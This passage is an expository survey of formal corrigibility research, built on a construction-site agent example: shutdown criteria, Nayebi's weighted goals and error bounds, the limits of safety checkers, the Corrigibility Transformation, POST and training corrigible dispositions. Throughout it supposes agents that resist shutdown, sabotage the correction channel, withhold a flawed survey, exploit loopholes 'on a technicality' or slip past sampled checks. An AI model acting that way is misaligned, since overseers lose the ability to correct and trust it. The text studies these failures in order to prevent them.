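A short list of conditions can be sufficient for a limited purpose. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions of shutdown instructability leaves its overseers no worse off, on average, than the baseline. They also describe a way to build such an agent, called constrained optimisation. The designer discards every plan that fails any of the three conditions, then picks the remaining plan with the highest task score. If at least one plan passes, the resulting agent is shutdown instructable.

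Deciding which plans pass is difficult because vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the overseers, so the recipe requires that information as an input. Carey and Everitt don't regard this as a satisfactory solution, because a corrigible agent is supposed to remain correctable when its designers are wrong about what is good for the overseers.

In an example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting that they can always correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent tries to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. If an assessor used the same measure of satisfaction to judge vigilance, letting the agent continue would always look better than stopping it, so overseers who never pressed the shutdown button would count as vigilant.

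It is easy to write a criterion that closes every loophole, such as "the agent never does anything its overseers would reject if they fully understood it." This rules out the early concrete, the hidden survey, the excavators and the flooded pit, but nobody can check it without knowing what the overseers would reject. At the other extreme, anyone with a stopwatch can check "the planning program ends within ten seconds", but that criterion permits almost everything.

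A finite criterion can therefore close every loophole if its terms may refer to what people want, if the agent's world is small enough to list, as it is for a program that only plays chess, or if the agent does nothing. It probably can't for a useful agent on a building site that is judged only by things an inspector can measure. Nobody has proved this, but each new supplier, machine or contract may be something the people who wrote the criterion didn't anticipate.

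### Nayebi's five goals

Nayebi tries to avoid putting the overseers' true utility into the agent's goals. Nayebi first considers settings where an agent gets no reward once it is off, but can tamper with its reward to receive more than twice the best genuine reward forever. Some outcomes that people consider catastrophic also earn the agent a small positive reward. Nayebi proves that no single ordinary reward score meets all five of the 2015 desiderata in every such setting.

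In the alternative design, the agent has three options in each round: act without asking, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. It can also send messages. The design scores each choice on five goals, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights in this example are illustrative.

| Goal, in order of priority | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 1 for waiting; −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 700 |
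| Keep the off switch working | 0 if the chance that it works is unchanged; as low as −1 otherwise | 500 |
| Tell the truth | 1 if every statement is true; −1 otherwise | 400 |
| Have a low impact | 0 for no impact; as low as −1 for a large one | 300 |
| Do the task | Between −10 and 10 | 1 |

If the agent acts without approval, it loses 2 × 700 = 1,400 points. Suppose that doing so also let it tell the truth where it would otherwise have lied, avoid the largest possible impact, and turn the worst task result into the best. It would gain 800 + 300 + 20 = 1,120 points, which is less than the 1,400 it would lose, so it waits.

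The impact goal needs more care because small impacts carry small penalties. An impact of 0.1 loses the agent 30 points, more than it can ever gain from the task, but an impact of 0.05 loses it only 15. Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to a fixed step, such as 0.1, so that none is too small to matter.

Nayebi also includes an auxiliary goal that penalises the agent for changing its own five goals or getting someone else to change them. The finished design still adds everything into one number, but according to Nayebi it escapes the opening proof because of the size of the gaps between the weights.

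Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent following the best policy always waits for approval, so its site manager would have to approve everything it did. The agent also leaves the off switch as it was, tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible, and it pursues the task only within those limits.

### How much error the design can tolerate

For one round, Nayebi's bound on the chance of a safety violation by an agent with imperfectly learned goals is

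P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

Each Δ is the margin by which a safety goal outweighs everything ranked against it. The weights above give margins of 280, 480 and 10, so the first bracket is about 0.106. If the planning error and the scoring error are both 0.02, the chance of failure is at most 0.106 × 0.10, or about 1%.

That standard is demanding because the total score can range from −1,910 to 1,110, so an error of 0.02 is about one part in 150,000 of that range. The bound also depends on the largest error in any possible situation, not the average. A learned score could be very accurate on ordinary days but badly wrong on the day the crane catches fire, in which case the bound would guarantee very little.

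The result for jobs of many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. It assumes that every margin is larger than

2 × B_max × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much the agent values the next round compared with this one, and B_max is the sum of all five weights, with the task weight multiplied by the highest task score. The weights fall from first to last, so B_max is more than four times the weight on low impact. But the third margin can't be larger than that weight. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers agents that care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. A construction agent needs far more patience than that, and at a discount of 0.95 the theorem doesn't apply at all.

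Lowering γ also loosens the bound. When γ is 0.1, the factor that grows with the length of the job exceeds a billion after ten rounds.

The other guarantees for long jobs are weak too. Nayebi represents gradual loss of control with a meter from 0 to 1, and bounds the chance that the meter passes a given level while the agent otherwise behaves safely. Over ten rounds, the bound on the chance of passing the halfway mark is about 99%. The guarantee that people benefit is informative only if the agent's lowest expected task score while behaving safely equals the highest possible score, and even then it allows no error.

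The single-round results are more useful, but they rest on assumptions that matter when checking for loopholes. Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that its overseers are vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes both vigilance and caution. The truth goal gives full marks if every statement the agent makes is true, so an agent can get full marks without mentioning the ground survey. Nayebi relies on the impact goal to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, and that goal would also have to block silence that leads to them.

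In the 2025 version of the paper, Nayebi called the framework implementable and suggested how to measure each goal in current language models. For waiting, the measure was the probability that the model produces a stop token, the symbol that ends its output. This is easy to measure, but we can't learn anything about the excavators from it. Nayebi claims less in the 2026 version, which states that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

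The design still improves on a single blended score, because separate goals at least let an assessor see which one is supposed to take priority. Nayebi complains that common training methods merge every norm into one learned number, with no guarantee that obedience will take priority when it conflicts with the task.

### What undecidability rules out

Nayebi also asks whether a program could check hacked agents for safety. No program can correctly determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

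A perfect safety checker can't exist. For any computer program, we can build an agent that does nothing while the program runs and knocks down a wall if it ever finishes. A perfect checker could determine whether the wall will fall, and therefore whether the program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

The proof concerns only a checker that has to handle every agent, including ones built to defeat it. A designer has to understand only one agent, and can choose one that is easy to understand. Programmers often prove that a particular program will finish, and Turing's result doesn't stop them. The construction agent's designers could send all its commands through a simple gate that blocks everything after a press. They could then prove that the gate works without analysing the agent's plans, though the proof would cover only commands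 sent through the gate.

The result matters more to someone who receives an agent that unknown people have changed, and it is also a reason to distrust any product advertised as a universal safety test. For a large neural network, though, the practical obstacle is usually that nobody understands the network well enough to write a proof, even if one exists.

Nayebi's solution is to check only a limited number of steps. According to Nayebi, a program that uses random numbers can then do the check in a reasonable time and report "safe" or "unsafe" without revealing the agent's weights or its users' data.

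This claim seems too strong as stated, because the proposition defines safety as a failure probability of exactly zero. An agent that tosses a coin forty times and misbehaves only if every toss comes up heads has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, so a checker that runs it a million times will almost certainly call it safe. Sampling can show that failures are rare, which may be all an assessor needs, but it can't show that they are impossible. Checking the first thousand steps also doesn't rule out damage on step 1,001.

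### Making acceptance cost nothing

*Corrigibility Transformation* takes a different approach to redesign, starting from the goal the agent already has. Suppose the construction agent expects its overseers to change its plans. Building normally would score 10 if it kept its current goal but only 4 if it accepted the change. For a cost of 1, it could disable the channel that delivers changes. The transformation then has three steps:

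1. Give the agent a free way to reject changes. It no longer has any reason to pay for sabotage.
2. Score each action by what the original goal predicts it would achieve if the agent rejected changes. Pay that score immediately, whether or not the agent actually rejects them, and make the agent care only about the immediate payment.
3. Add a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting changes.

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
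|---|---|---|
| Builds normally, rejects changes | 10 | 10 |
| Builds normally, accepts changes | 4 | 10.1 |
| Disables the channel, rejects changes | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the channel, accepts changes | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed agent builds normally and accepts changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't include resisting changes as an end in itself. The method also doesn't reduce performance before a change arrives, provided that a condition on how the agent's goal affects its surroundings is met.

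Like utility indifference, the method gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a correction, but it avoids the coin-toss problem. The agent is scored on what would happen if it ignored the button, so it gains nothing from an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, because the coin still lands tails half the time.

The method was tested in two small simulated worlds. In one, the agent had to cross squares that might shut it down, some with proper authority and some without, and it was supposed to disable only those without. The transformed agent usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the other, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. A large reward for accepting changes also worked fairly well there, but agents trained that way often ignored a ripe fruit beside them and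 went looking for a correction.

The basic version doesn't address the excavators. An extension penalises a list of actions known to create agents that people can't correct, but this has the same problem as adding clauses. *Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges that if uncorrectable sub-agents are very useful, the agent has a reason to avoid the list "on a technicality". Another gap is sabotage that does the agent no harm, so the designers have to make sure that interfering with the channel always has a significant downside for it. It is also odd to give an untrusted agent a way to reject changes without penalty, because if training fails to produce the intended goal, the agent can use it to refuse correction.

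Even a perfect transformation would cover only part of corrigibility. The agent may do permanent damage before anyone changes its goal, and accepting changes doesn't help if nobody knows of a better goal to give it.

### A simple criterion behind the complicated ones

Thornley accepts that a simple criterion will leave gaps but argues for having one anyway. Developers will first try to make agents that always do what people want and, as a backup, train them to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley supports both approaches but worries that they may both fail because they depend on complicated human preferences. To learn what counts as resisting, for example, an agent has to know a great deal about people, because it must distinguish avoiding shutdown by manipulating its user from avoiding it by satisfying them.

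The third line of defence is POST, under which an agent has no preference between lives of different lengths. It requires no particular view of what people want, so it should be easier to train. It also lets designers give the agent almost any other preferences, as long as the agent doesn't value resistance for its own sake.

The lines of defence can support each other. A weak, patchy aversion to resisting shutdown might fail on its own. But it gives the agent a slight reason not to resist, and a neutral agent won't act against even a slight reason in order to change how long it runs. This is a strong argument for keeping a simple criterion after its loopholes are known, as long as nobody treats it as the whole defence.

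A simple criterion can make the agent less useful, which Thorstad calls a safety tax. In the coin-collecting games used to test POST, an ordinary agent learns to press a button that lengthens the game, while a neutral agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 each time and the neutral agent would average 50.5. Adding coins to the long game increases this loss without limit.

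Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and who overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers objections of this kind by saying that the comparison assumes a preference for staying out of jail, and a neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a long life.

That answers the charge of bad reasoning, but the agent still loses the coins. How much this matters depends on whether someone else can keep the agent running. If the construction agent is neutral, it may not spend anything to renew its server contract before it runs out on Friday, but the site manager can renew it in two minutes. The loss is greater when the agent works alone for months and must keep itself running. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that ignoring the odds of shutdown can let very unlikely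 events dominate the agent's choices.

The other designs have different drawbacks. Nayebi's agent waits for approval every time, which takes up the overseers' attention. Utility indifference doesn't reduce task performance before anyone presses the shutdown button, but the agent won't use any resources to keep itself stoppable. Thorstad argues that developers should find out how likely dangerous resistance is before deciding whether to accept a safety tax. That is sensible, though overseers also use shutdown to change their plans, and they may be willing to accept the tax for that reason even if resistance is rare.

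### The gaps that other people fill

Employers have never written a complete criterion either. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. Both leave things out because nobody can foresee everything and some of what matters is hard to describe or measure. If somebody puts a vase in the path of a worker carrying boxes, the worker walks round it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases.

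Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that ordinary contracts work because courts supply missing terms, customs settle what a reasonable person would do, and workers know what colleagues would think of them. In a 1972 case involving the British railway unions, for example, judges read an unwritten duty into a rule book. An AI agent that has only written instructions to carry boxes will knock over a vase in its path. They therefore propose building agents that can fill gaps as people do, by working out what their community would expect.

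A shutdown criterion may not need to spell out every requirement. A builder's contract doesn't fail because it omits groundwater pumps, as long as everyone involved would understand that the pumps stay on. But builders know that a court can punish them for exploiting a gap. The comparison is weaker for an agent that doesn't care what happens after shutdown, because it has less reason to worry about punishment.

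### Calling a property by its own name

The word "corrigible" causes some overconfidence. When Holtman published a design with proofs that it met six formal properties, Alexander Turner objected to calling the result corrigibility. Turner thought the proofs established a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some situations. Turner asked, for example, how an agent that sees only a 0 or a 1 from its button could tell whether a person had pressed the button or a rock had fallen on it.

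Holtman replied that mathematicians routinely give everyday words technical meanings, and that the paper stated its definitions and limits. That defence is fair among specialists, but a site manager who reads "provably corrigible" on a certificate may reasonably expect the agent to be honest about cracks. Turner handled a similar problem by writing the formal quantity as "POWER" and keeping "power" for the ordinary idea. An assessor can similarly certify that an agent "stops within ten seconds of an authorised signal" without mentioning corrigibility.

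### Training an agent to want correction

After surveying easy fixes in their 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues said they instead wanted a system that somehow understands it may be flawed. They admitted that they were nowhere near being able to formalise one. Later writers have suggested training such a disposition without formalising it first.

Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that overseers want to be well informed, to keep control and to be able to fix mistakes, so an agent trained to do what they would approve of should help with all three. The agent needn't be perfect, because one that is roughly corrigible will help people find and repair its remaining faults. Christiano described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an agent that starts out roughly corrigible will tend to become more so.

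Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be the agent's only goal. If the agent also wants to build walls or make people happy, that other goal may compete with correction, and training may strengthen it instead of corrigibility. Harms thinks honesty, caution and willingness to shut down all come from one fairly simple idea: the agent treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to put its overseers in a position to fix it. The main drawback is that such an agent has no values of its own that would lead it to refuse a malicious overseer.

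Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its Claude models should behave and why, combines the two approaches. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to have good values but to give higher priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to take part, but it may not resist correction through lies, sabotage or escape. Anthropic explains its reasons, but wants the priority to hold even if Claude finds them unconvincing.

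Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The last requirement targets the search for exceptions that worried Soares and colleagues. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there was no evidence about whether it works.

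A broad disposition has an advantage over the formal criteria because nobody has to think of a clause for each loophole. A construction agent that wanted its overseers to be able to correct it would mention the concrete before pouring it, include the bad survey in its report and show someone how to run the pumps.

### How far the training carries

This advantage depends on whether the disposition appears in situations the training didn't include. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test scores but not its results in separate audits.

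That last result suggests a risk in repairing loopholes one at a time. If developers find that their agent pours concrete early and train it on a hundred examples of early concrete, they could get an agent that is careful with concrete but still reckless with contracts. Explaining the reasons to the agent seems to generalize better.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is evidence against assuming that current training puts a model inside Christiano's valley, even if that valley exists.

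Another drawback of relying on a disposition is vagueness. Two assessors who agree that a corrigible agent "keeps its overseers informed" may disagree about whether it should have mentioned a hairline crack. A formal criterion can also be wrong about the crack, but both assessors would get the same answer from it.

The broad definitions also refer to what the agent is trying to do, which can be hard to tell from its behaviour. An agent that books an inspection during the manager's holiday may be avoiding scrutiny or may have misread the calendar. Carey and Everitt point out that formalising the 2015 definition directly would probably require a formal account of intention. Their own behavioural definition does not need one.

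The last drawback is that no test covers a whole disposition. Nobody can draw a random sample from all the situations an agent might meet, so a thousand good results in familiar settings are weak evidence of how it will behave in an unfamiliar one. An assessor can still use formal criteria, such as obedience or the early-concrete comparison, to test one aspect of the disposition in situations unlike those in the training data. The designers should keep some of these tests out of training, or they will soon be measuring how well the agent has learned the tests.

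### Checking the repair

Fixing one loophole can open another. If the designers require approval for every irreversible step, the agent gains a reason to influence whoever gives approval. If they require it to hand over instructions for the pumps, somebody has to check that the instructions work. After any change, the assessor should repeat the tests for all four loopholes, including the tests the agent passed before.

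The designers should also write down why they added each clause. Suppose they make the agent wait four days before pouring concrete so that the manager has time to object. If the manager later goes away for two weeks, an agent that knows only the rule will pour after four days, while one that understands the reason will wait for the manager to come back or ask who is in charge.
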